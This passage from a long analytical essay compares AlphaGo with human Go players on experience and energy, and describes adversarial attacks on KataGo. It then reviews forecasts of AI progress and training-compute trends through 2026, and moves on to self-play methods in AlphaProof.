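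In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, while the AlphaGo he faced had learned from 100 million or more. DeepMind had retrained the program several times, each time on 30 million new games. Lake and colleagues find it impressive that Lee could compete at all, and propose that researchers instead aim for a program that beats a world-class player after the amount and kind of training that human champions receive.

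Counting games makes AlphaGo look less efficient than it was. For the 2016 value network, DeepMind kept a single position from each of its 30 million games. If it did the same for the version that played Lee, 100 million games provided 100 million positions. Lee's 50,000 games, at 150 moves each, contained about 7.5 million. AlphaGo's advantage is then about 13 to 1 in positions, compared with 2,000 to 1 in games. This correction does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which trained on positions from throughout its games and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Its first run generated over a trillion simulated positions, though people also consider positions that never appear on the board.

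The 2016 version of AlphaGo without a value network learned only from human games, so its amount of experience was closer to a human's. Its policy network had studied 160,000 games, about three times as many as Lee had played, and the program was still about 490 Elo points weaker than Fan Hui. The comparison is rough, because Lee also studied other people's games and had teachers, while the program received only the moves, without explanation. But it suggests that AlphaGo's methods in 2016 could not have reached professional strength from as many games as a professional plays.

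Lake and colleagues found a similar gap in Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's Atari program trained for the equivalent of 924 hours, almost 500 times a professional player's two hours of practice, and scored less than a tenth as much as the professional. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but still needed hundreds of hours of training. Two of the researchers matched the professional's score after watching two minutes of expert play and practicing for at most 20 minutes.

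People can also adapt what they know to changed rules. Lake and colleagues list variants of Go that human players can pick up quickly, played on larger boards, on boards with holes and on a torus. AlphaGo was far more specialised. DeepMind trained its value network for games in which White receives exactly 7½ points, so the company had to use non-standard rules when testing AlphaGo with handicap stones.

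A reviewer of an early draft by Lake and colleagues objected that people and the Atari program were effectively solving different tasks, since a person comes to each new game with years of other experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people learn quickly because they bring knowledge about objects, goals and causes, so a program meant to learn like a person needs some form of that knowledge too.

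Another objection is that evolution should count as training. On this view, the brain had an immense amount of practice before birth, and a program's millions of games make up for not having it. Lake and colleagues accept that people have a much richer starting point, and take no firm position on how much of it is innate. But they doubt that more data alone would give a fixed network the same starting point, because evolution also changed the structure of the brain, while ordinary training only adjusts a network's weights. The objection is a good reason not to treat 50,000 games as all the training behind a professional's play, but evolution did not select for playing Go, and nobody knows how to express its contribution as a number of games.

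In Go, the strongest objection is that players learn from earlier players. Lee did not have to invent the standard corner sequences, because others had already found and taught them. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games over thousands of years, distilled into patterns, proverbs and books. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover this knowledge from the rules, so its 4.9 million games are better compared with the millions that humanity has played than with the games of one professional. On that comparison, its use of experience looks far less wasteful. The same argument does not apply to the 2016 AlphaGo, which learned from human moves and still played tens of millions of games.

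### Energy

People often say that AlphaGo needed tens of thousands of times as much power as Lee Sedol's brain. The usual figure for a brain is 20 watts. Estimates for AlphaGo range from 10 kilowatts to a megawatt, depending on which chips people count and how much power they assume each one used.

Mattheij, in *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, estimated 1 megawatt for the 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs reported by The Economist, assuming 200 watts each. Those figures give 440 kilowatts. Malik (2018) cites a figure of 300 kilowatts from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, without the assumptions behind it. DeepMind's chart, published by Silver and Hassabis, uses thermal design power, the heat a chip's cooling must be able to remove. This is close to the most power a chip can draw for long periods and doesn't measure what it used in the match. Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns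 To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* gives the unit as watts.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total power | Multiple of a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattheij, as stated | 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs | 1,000 kW | 50,000 |
| Mattheij, corrected | the same, at 200 W each | 440 kW | 22,000 |
| Roy, in Malik | not stated | 300 kW | 15,000 |
| DeepMind, AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | just over 40 kW | 2,000 |
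| DeepMind, AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | about 10 kW | 500 |

Much of the difference comes from the ordinary processors. DeepMind's chart leaves them out, so its totals are too low. Mattheij's estimate probably overstates their share, because it treats each one as a separate chip. DeepMind's paper lists 48 processors in a single machine, so these are almost certainly cores, and one chip contains many. If each chip had 16 cores and used 200 watts, the 1,202 processors in the Fan Hui match would have needed about 15 kilowatts. Adding the GPUs brings the total to about 55 kilowatts, roughly the power used by 2,750 human brains.

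The figure for human power use is also open to argument. In a 2017 forum thread, *Will AI ever beat humans at Go with energy parity?*, one Go player put the brain at 20 watts and the whole body at about 100. Another replied that a brain can't work without its body, so the fair figure is 100 to 150 watts, and that the computer's figure should likewise cover the entire machine. Counting the whole body instead of only the brain reduces every multiple in the table by a factor of five or more.

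Comparisons with the brain often mix the computing power a program uses in training with what it uses in play, as Caches to Caches points out. Smithsonian Magazine, for instance, compared a 20-watt brain with the 5,000 TPUs that AlphaZero used in training, at an estimated 200 watts each. This compares a person thinking about a game with a program still learning to play.

The human counterpart of training energy is the energy a person uses while growing up and learning. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* equates the power used in Zero's three-day run with that of 12,760 human brains. This works out at two brains, or 40 watts, for each of its estimated 6,380 TPUs. Over three days, 12,760 brains use as much energy as one brain does in 105 years, or about as much as the brains of three 35-year-old professionals have used in their lives. At 200 watts per TPU, the figure would be about 15 professionals.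 These estimates leave out the cooling and the other machines, and they count all the energy a person's brain has used as Go training. Even so, both are far smaller than the usual figure of 12,760 brains. DeepMind could also copy the finished program without training it again.

A Go program can probably already beat top professionals on the energy of a human body, at least in ordinary games, though the player who started the forum thread expected this to take a very long time, if it ever happened. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a KataGo network from late 2023 becomes superhuman at 64 simulations per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that 10 million simulations take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, or fewer than about 2,800 per second. At half that speed, 64 simulations take about a twentieth of a second. A computer drawing 1,000 watts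 would use about 50 joules on the move, while a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute of thought. Small searches use a GPU less efficiently than large ones, but the computer could use 20 times as much energy and still use less than the brain.

Training also takes less energy than it used to. KataGo's 2019 run took the equivalent of 513 days on a single GPU, or about 3,700 kilowatt-hours for a GPU that draws 300 watts. A human brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years.

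### What a fair match would hold equal

Mattheij compares the match in Seoul to a race between a runner and a Formula 1 car. The car wins, but nobody concludes that it is the better athlete. Mattheij thinks the important achievement will come when a program beats the world champion using no more power than the champion does.

The matches with Fan Hui and Lee gave both sides equal thinking time, which is the easiest condition to enforce and the one that human players already accept. Equal time favours whichever side can do more in a second, and DeepMind could increase what AlphaGo did in that time by adding machines, an option Lee did not have.

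The forum thread proposed limiting AlphaGo's thinking time so that both sides used the same amount of energy. If AlphaGo Lee drew 10 kilowatts, as DeepMind reported, and Lee's body used 100 watts, the program would have had 72 seconds against Lee's two hours. Cutting computation by a factor of 100 means halving it between six and seven times. At the rate DeepMind measured on its larger machines, this would have lowered AlphaGo's rating by 300 to 400 Elo points, which might have changed the result in Seoul. On small machines, the rating fell much more with each halving.

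Two programs can be compared on equal hardware, but it is unclear what equal hardware would mean for a brain and a computer. Miles Brundage, then an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told The Economist that AlphaGo's lead over other programs came at least partly from its stronger hardware. Even so, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Those programs also ran on one machine each, without GPUs, though DeepMind gave each the best hardware the program supported.

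Lake and colleagues asked for equal experience, which is the hardest condition to define. Anyone arranging such a match would have to decide whether a player's teachers, books and evolutionary history count as experience. But the match would test how much a learner gets from each game, which the other conditions do not.

The right comparison depends on what people want to learn from the match. Someone choosing a program to analyse games cares whether it finds better moves, and its computing power matters only as an expense. Someone asking whether a program learns as people do should compare players with equal experience, so the Seoul match provides little evidence on that question. The result also doesn't show how much better methods and more computation each contributed, because DeepMind had improved both.

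None of these conditions gives the human time to study the program. Five games leave little chance to find a weakness and learn to exploit it.

### When the stronger program loses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only aim is to beat one particular opponent. Its opponent was KataGo, which was frozen so that it could not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search.

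The first adversary took about 20 GPU-days to train and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, at a point where computer scoring favoured the adversary. After a simple hand-written rule restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It exposed a deeper problem, which is that KataGo can badly misjudge whether certain large groups of its own stones are safe. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which was using 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group. Training the adversary took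 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. But it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent such a circle.

More computing power during play reduced the problem but did not remove it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move, and 72% of another 50 when it used 10 million.

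Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should win about 3 games in 1,000. Other people repeated the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong programs, so the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo. *Adversarial Policies* also describes work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 65% of games when the copy used 800 simulations.

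KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that showed the problem. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 simulations. But after the researchers trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 simulations.

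Tom Tseng and colleagues tested repairs more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, published in June 2024. They examined KataGo's later networks, which had trained on more of these positions, and tried two other approaches. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. After each repair, they trained new adversaries:

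| Repair | Simulations per move by the repaired program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More added positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the repairs stopped new attacks from succeeding, though some made them harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round training in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Another exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games at 512 simulations, after training with 6% as much computation as its opponent.

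The transformer result is evidence against the suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolutional layers learn a local way of judging groups that fails for large ones. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is the more likely cause, because a program that only meets opponents with its own strength and habits of judgement may never see the positions that would expose a shared mistake. They suggest that methods such as AlphaStar's league or DeepNash's training might be more robust. Neither study compared Go programs trained with and without human games, so it remains unknown whether human games would have prevented the weakness. Online players did supply some of the positions added to repair it.

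Defending against known attacks took little computation. Finding new ones took 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. However, the repaired networks did not apply what they had learned to variations that people see as nearly the same problem. A human novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

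## What forecasters concluded from AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

People also used the two programs as evidence about how fast AI in general would progress. To do so, they had to judge how much of the programs' strength came from new methods and how much from computing power or human games.

### Adjusting AlphaGo for its resources

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui looked like a sudden jump, and some experts had expected such a win to take another decade. The day before the match with Lee Sedol began, Miles Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that the jump was smaller than it looked. One or two people had built Facebook's Go program, and Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, including experienced Go programmers, and ran AlphaGo on as many as 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. It also had a large set of human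 games. He argued that forecasters should adjust for hardware, data and effort before comparing AlphaGo with the earlier trend, and be surprised only by any difference that remains.

The hardware adjustment relies on DeepMind's scaling study. With one GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2181, which Brundage called only slightly higher than Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. Crazy Stone was rated 1929, so AlphaGo's lead was 252 points, enough to win about 81% of games. The version that beat Fan Hui led Crazy Stone by 1,211 points, so most of that lead appeared only when DeepMind added hardware.

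But comparing programs on equal hardware understates what DeepMind had achieved. Crazy Stone couldn't use GPUs at all, while AlphaGo's networks let it use them to play better. With a single GPU, AlphaGo probably also had too few network evaluations for its search.

A better comparison is with Tian and Zhu's program at Facebook, which also learned from human games and reached 5 dan amateur. According to Brundage, its largest version ran on 64 GPUs. AlphaGo needed only 8 GPUs to play at about the level of Fan Hui, a professional. AlphaGo used 48 CPUs to the Facebook program's 8, but it is hard to explain its advantage by hardware alone. The value network, which Facebook's program lacked, added 474 points in DeepMind's ablation.

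Thompson and colleagues' regression allows a rough adjustment for hardware. If one GPU did as much work as 100 ordinary processors, the version that played Fan Hui had the equivalent of about 18,800 processors, roughly 400 times as many as a machine with 48. At 246 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, the extra hardware would account for about 640 of the 1,211 points. If one GPU did the work of 1,000 processors, the hardware would account for about 880.

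By this estimate, AlphaGo was still 330 to 570 points stronger than expected from its hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had improved by an average of 84 points per year since the 1970s, so this lead equals four to seven years of progress. The estimate is crude because the two sets of ratings use different scales, and Go programs typically fell about 400 points above or below the regression line. The estimated lead is also too small because the regression counts some gains from better methods as hardware gains. AlphaGo was probably ahead of the trend, but by much less than the headlines suggested.

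Adjusting for data makes less difference, since Facebook's researchers also had KGS games but produced a weaker program. Brundage wrote that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained a version by self-play alone. If self-play proved sufficient, he added, people should raise their estimate of how well these methods scale and generalise. AlphaGo Zero showed that it was 19 months later. Nobody can adjust for effort in a comparable way, because there is no scale for what 20 skilled people add to a Go program.

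Brundage also looked at earlier forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year off. Progress then slowed, so a forecaster extending the trend in 2015 would have given a later date. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take at most five years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and that nobody had modelled the trend carefully enough to say more.

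Brundage's own forecast for the Lee Sedol match extended DeepMind's relationship between GPUs and Elo rating to about five minutes of calculation per move, instead of 2 seconds. This is a 150-fold increase, or a little over seven doublings. AlphaGo gained 54 points per doubling above 8 GPUs, and at that rate the extra time would add about 390 points to the largest version's rating of 3168. The total is close to the rating of about 3500 that Brundage gave Lee, and he judged that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

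DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3739 in games with only 5 seconds per move. The version that played Fan Hui was rated about 3140, so much of the improvement came from retraining and new chips, not more time per move. The forecast was right about the winner, but the extra time was not the main reason AlphaGo won.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 how quickly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky expected that a single system would eventually start improving itself and surpass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, which they called "foom". Hanson expected many companies to improve AI together, because he thought a capable system depends mostly on accumulated knowledge, specialised tools and other content that no single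 project could quickly recreate.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's result as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had spent centuries developing Go openings and tactics and teaching them to children. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, and the program became stronger. Hanson's view also implied that one laboratory should not pull far ahead, since everyone would buy components from the same market. DeepMind had pulled far ahead with a simpler design than before. In two years, computer Go had gone from never beating a professional on equal terms to being far stronger than any professional, without any program redesigning itself.

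Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general intelligence. But he argued that if even general AI had to develop slowly, one domain at a time and with parts from many companies, then a narrow program should not have advanced so fast. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He wrote that people who relied on this reply should say openly that they were assuming the real world contains facts that even a very fast learner could not acquire quickly.

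Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes another form of the argument, which is that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology yet broke the trend in Go performance. Gradual progress in the technology therefore doesn't guarantee gradual progress in ability.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that AI could make the economy grow faster, but that the dispute was over whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. A Go program is little evidence of that.

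Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool that outperforms people at particular tasks. Earlier examples include sorting algorithms, which order lists faster than any person can, and linear regression, which finds patterns in numbers that people would miss. Programmers solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part, so a better simple tool doesn't show that simple tools will be enough. Hanson thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

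Hanson told AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, that "big, lumpy innovations" that made a large difference to a system's performance would change his mind (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). AlphaGo Zero contained something close to this, since changing the network's layers and combining its two networks added about 1,200 Elo points in DeepMind's experiment. But the improved layers came from image recognition, so the gain also depended on the sharing between projects that Hanson had predicted.

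### How the arguments have held up

Whether a program needs human knowledge to play well depends on the game. Later programs confirmed Yudkowsky's view for Go, and Stratego programs also became superhuman without human games. But in DeepMind's StarCraft II experiment, the program trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent it was tested against, and in seven-player Diplomacy, a program trained without human data was average among human players. These results favour Hanson, because games with more hidden information or more need for cooperation are more like the real world. However, other programs have since learned some games with hidden information without human examples.

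AlphaGo Zero learned quickly partly because of its hardware. Its three days of training took an estimated 50 TPU-years of computation. Progress in Go also looks less abrupt over a longer period. According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest and reached superhuman level in 2017, at least 30 years later. Yudkowsky's two-year count begins with the first victory over a professional, near the top of the human range.

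AlphaGo moved quickly through the last part of the human skill range. Brundage noted that changing only the hardware took it from amateur to professional strength, and he inferred that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step. Scott Alexander likewise calls AlphaGo "a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines" in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

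DeepMind's lead did not last. By 2020 Facebook, the Leela Zero volunteers and David Wu had all trained superhuman Go programs with the same basic method, and Wu used fewer than 30 GPUs. Yudkowsky had suggested that other groups might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked TPUs or the expertise to build it, but neither obstacle stopped these groups for long.

The most detailed comparison of the two men's forecasts is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their debate from 2008 to 2013, written after the release of the language model GPT-4. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whose view would have left a reader more surprised by later events. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a database of hand-written facts that Hanson considered promising, would not lead to AI. He was also closer to the truth in expecting AI before anyone could simulate a scanned human brain. Hanson was right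 that AI designs would converge and that improvements in one system would help others.

The clearest difference was over computing power. Yudkowsky had insisted that algorithms mattered far more, and estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. The reviewer wrote that anyone who believed this would have been extremely surprised by the following years, when almost every advance used much more computation. The reviewer judged Hanson's record slightly better overall.

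The reviewer considered the importance of human content too close to call, but leaned slightly toward Hanson because GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written. The reviewer also wrongly cited Dota 2 as a game that AI could not learn without human data. OpenAI Five started from random play, although its programmers supplied rewards based on their knowledge of the game.

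Some readers objected to other verdicts. One argued that it seems nearly impossible for two language models to exchange what they have learned. Another also sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch. This reader credited Yudkowsky for expecting short timelines and very general designs, which now look likely, and Hanson for emphasizing computing power and large investments. This assessment seems about right. Progress since 2017 has been far too fast to fit the estimate in Hanson's reply that human-level AI might take centuries, but it has also relied on computing power and human text far more than Yudkowsky's position implied.

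Years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computation, and both outperformed more specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about simple designs, but not his claim that a good design can do without human content, because these models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learned from human writing.

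### A 300,000-fold increase in training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the largest amount of computation used to train a well-known AI system had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Over the five decades before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

The starting point was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s, or 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. OpenAI assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time:

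$$2 \times 0.00158 \times 5.5 \times 0.33 \approx 0.006 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations, and aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. That uncertainty is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

OpenAI's trend reflects developers' willingness to scale up training more than improvements in chips. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and paying for them. Self-play suited this particularly well because thousands of chips can play separate games at the same time. AlexNet learned from images that people had already labelled, whereas most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into making its own training games. Part of the record computation at the end of OpenAI's trend therefore came from generating games to replace human ones.

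The trend also does not measure how much computation a given ability requires. OpenAI later estimated that, a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth of the training compute.

### Carey's milestones

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long the growth in computation used by the largest AI experiments could continue and what level it would reach. He put the cost of developing AlphaGo Zero at about 10 million dollars. If computation grew tenfold every year while chips became cheaper much more slowly, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend 20 billion dollars could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years by spending 200 billion dollars, or 1% of the country's annual output, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project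 took at its peak. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years.

Carey compared the computation that developers could afford with several estimates of what human-level AI might require. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for an 18-year childhood. He took 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1,000 petaflop/s, as a middle estimate for simulating a brain:

$$1{,}000 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 6.6 \text{ million petaflop/s-days}$$

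Carey reasoned that an AI with this much computation should learn about as much as an 18-year-old if its algorithm were as efficient as the brain's and it had similar data and built-in knowledge. The argument depends most on the assumption about the algorithm, because nobody knew how to write one that efficient. Estimates of the brain's computation also varied enormously. The lowest gave a childhood total of 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used about nine times that much. The highest gave a total far beyond any affordable experiment.

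Carey's other main milestone allowed for the possibility that AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass AlphaGo Lee. At one hour per game, a person would need about 285 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for 285 years would take about 100 million petaflop/s-days, 16 times the childhood figure. If OpenAI's trend continued, the largest experiment would reach that level 14 months after passing the childhood milestone.

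Carey thought that the games milestone could be too low or too high as an estimate of the computation needed for general intelligence. It could be too low because learning to do everything a person does should take more examples than learning Go. But it could be too high because AlphaGo Zero started without prior knowledge, which a general system might have, and because simulating a brain may take much more computation than the brain's thinking requires.

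He also wrote that the original AlphaGo, which started from human games, needed about a tenth as many games as Zero. This is wrong, because DeepMind also trained the 2016 program on more than 31 million self-play games. Human records may well have saved computation, but the number of games doesn't show it.

Carey's remaining milestone was the computation needed to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution. He expected even the lowest estimate to remain out of reach for decades.

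### What happened to the compute trend

Training compute kept growing, but much more slowly than OpenAI's trend. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives each model's training compute in operations, including fine-tuning. Its highest estimate in December 2026 was 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 11 million petaflop/s-days, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

| Amount of computation | Petaflop/s-days | When OpenAI's trend would have reached it | Position in December 2026 |
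|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | before 2018 | passed by 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | 2017 | passed |
| Childhood, middle estimate | 7 million | end of 2021 | passed in September 2026 |
| AlphaGo Zero's games | 100 million | early 2023 | largest estimate is about a tenth of this |
| Evolution, lowest estimate | 3 × 10²¹ | beyond affordable spending | far out of reach |

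A year earlier, the largest known run had nearly reached the middle childhood estimate of about 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Training runs were therefore nearly five years behind the trend at this point. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the growth to continue for another five years. That would have produced a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations by 2023, 17 times as many as GPT-6 Astra's.

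One reason the forecast failed is that the trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, whose training run was unusually large for its time. It used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's, whereas the largest run in 2017 would have used about 1,500 times as much if growth since AlexNet had matched the 4.3-fold annual rate that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, the record for training computation rose about 5,800-fold in almost nine years, doubling every eight or nine months. From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra, it grew an average of 4.6-fold a year, close to the Our World in Data rate.

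Growth has been somewhat faster among language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train the leading models has increased fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about half each year since 2023. Carey had projected that costs would rise five- to eightfold a year. Developers thus fell behind OpenAI's trend before they reached the spending limits he had calculated.

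If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would reach the level used for AlphaGo Zero's games in early 2028. Growth could be slower. About a third of it has come from longer training runs, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and there are economic reasons not to extend them further. The computing power of new AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI notes that their growth will depend more on total production once that share is large. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would reach AlphaGo Zero's level in early 2029.

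These dates describe only the largest runs with a published estimate. Our World in Data notes that about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no such estimate, so a larger run may already exist.

A model's training compute has also become a weak guide to what it can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in December 2026 that most Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A reply to the post says that the company's largest models may have used more. Some of the models under the limit advanced the frontier of capability with less than a fifth of the computation in Carey's middle childhood estimate,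 and about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's.

Forecasters are therefore looking for other measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A limit on loss alone would miss any gains from reinforcement learning, and AlphaGo Zero gained all of its strength that way, by learning from its own games.

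## Attempts to do without human data in mathematics and language models

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, expects AI systems outside games to move away from human examples too. He and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025).

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into periods. Programs such as AlphaZero and AlphaStar learned largely in simulators with a clear reward. Developers then turned to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text and handle a much wider range of tasks. Silver and Sutton write that imitating people "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They expect future systems to learn mostly from their own experience.

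They argue, in part, that most of the human text that could still improve a strong model is already in use or soon will be, and that it can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. In their view, artificial examples from a fixed procedure don't help for long, because the model outgrows them. The data has to improve along with the learner, as AlphaGo Zero's self-play games did.

Developers often reward a language model when a person likes its answer, before anyone has tried out the advice. Silver and Sutton think this creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the model can't learn strategies that its judges undervalue. They prefer rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a program that teaches Spanish, or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

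Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing programs never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones. They claim only that human data will stop being the main source of improvement, not that systems can do without it. They expect that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning, and they count users' reports, such as whether a cake tasted good, as part of a system's experience.

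### What Go provides that other tasks may not

AlphaGo Zero still had built-in knowledge, including the rules and a tree search, but much of what made its training work came from Go itself.

Go has exact rules, and even random games end with a clear score. A program can play as many games as its hardware allows. There are only two players, and one player's win is the other's loss. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

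| What Go provides | Formal proof | Programming | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | yes, a computer checks every step | yes, a computer runs the code | no |
| A clear score | yes, a proof is valid or it isn't | partly, since tests can miss faults | rarely |
| Unlimited cheap attempts | mostly, but someone has to supply problems | for short programs, less so for large ones | no, since results can take months |
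| One opponent of equal strength | no | no | no, and often many people with their own aims |

### AlphaProof and human mathematics

Formal proof is the closest of the three to Go. A mathematician using a formal language such as Lean writes each step so precisely that a computer can check it. DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to write such proofs. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the method in November 2025.

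According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It tries to prove or disprove a statement by searching through possible proof steps in Lean. Training on each valid proof it finds improves the language model, which helps AlphaProof solve harder problems. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, by learning from the moves that its search preferred.

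At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaProof with the medal, but the three problems it solved were worth 21 points.

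Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. The systems would have scored lower under the students' time limit. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, generating variations of the problems to train on, so the usual division between training compute and playing compute does not apply.

AlphaProof relied on people in several ways:

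- Its language model was already pretrained before it began learning to prove theorems.
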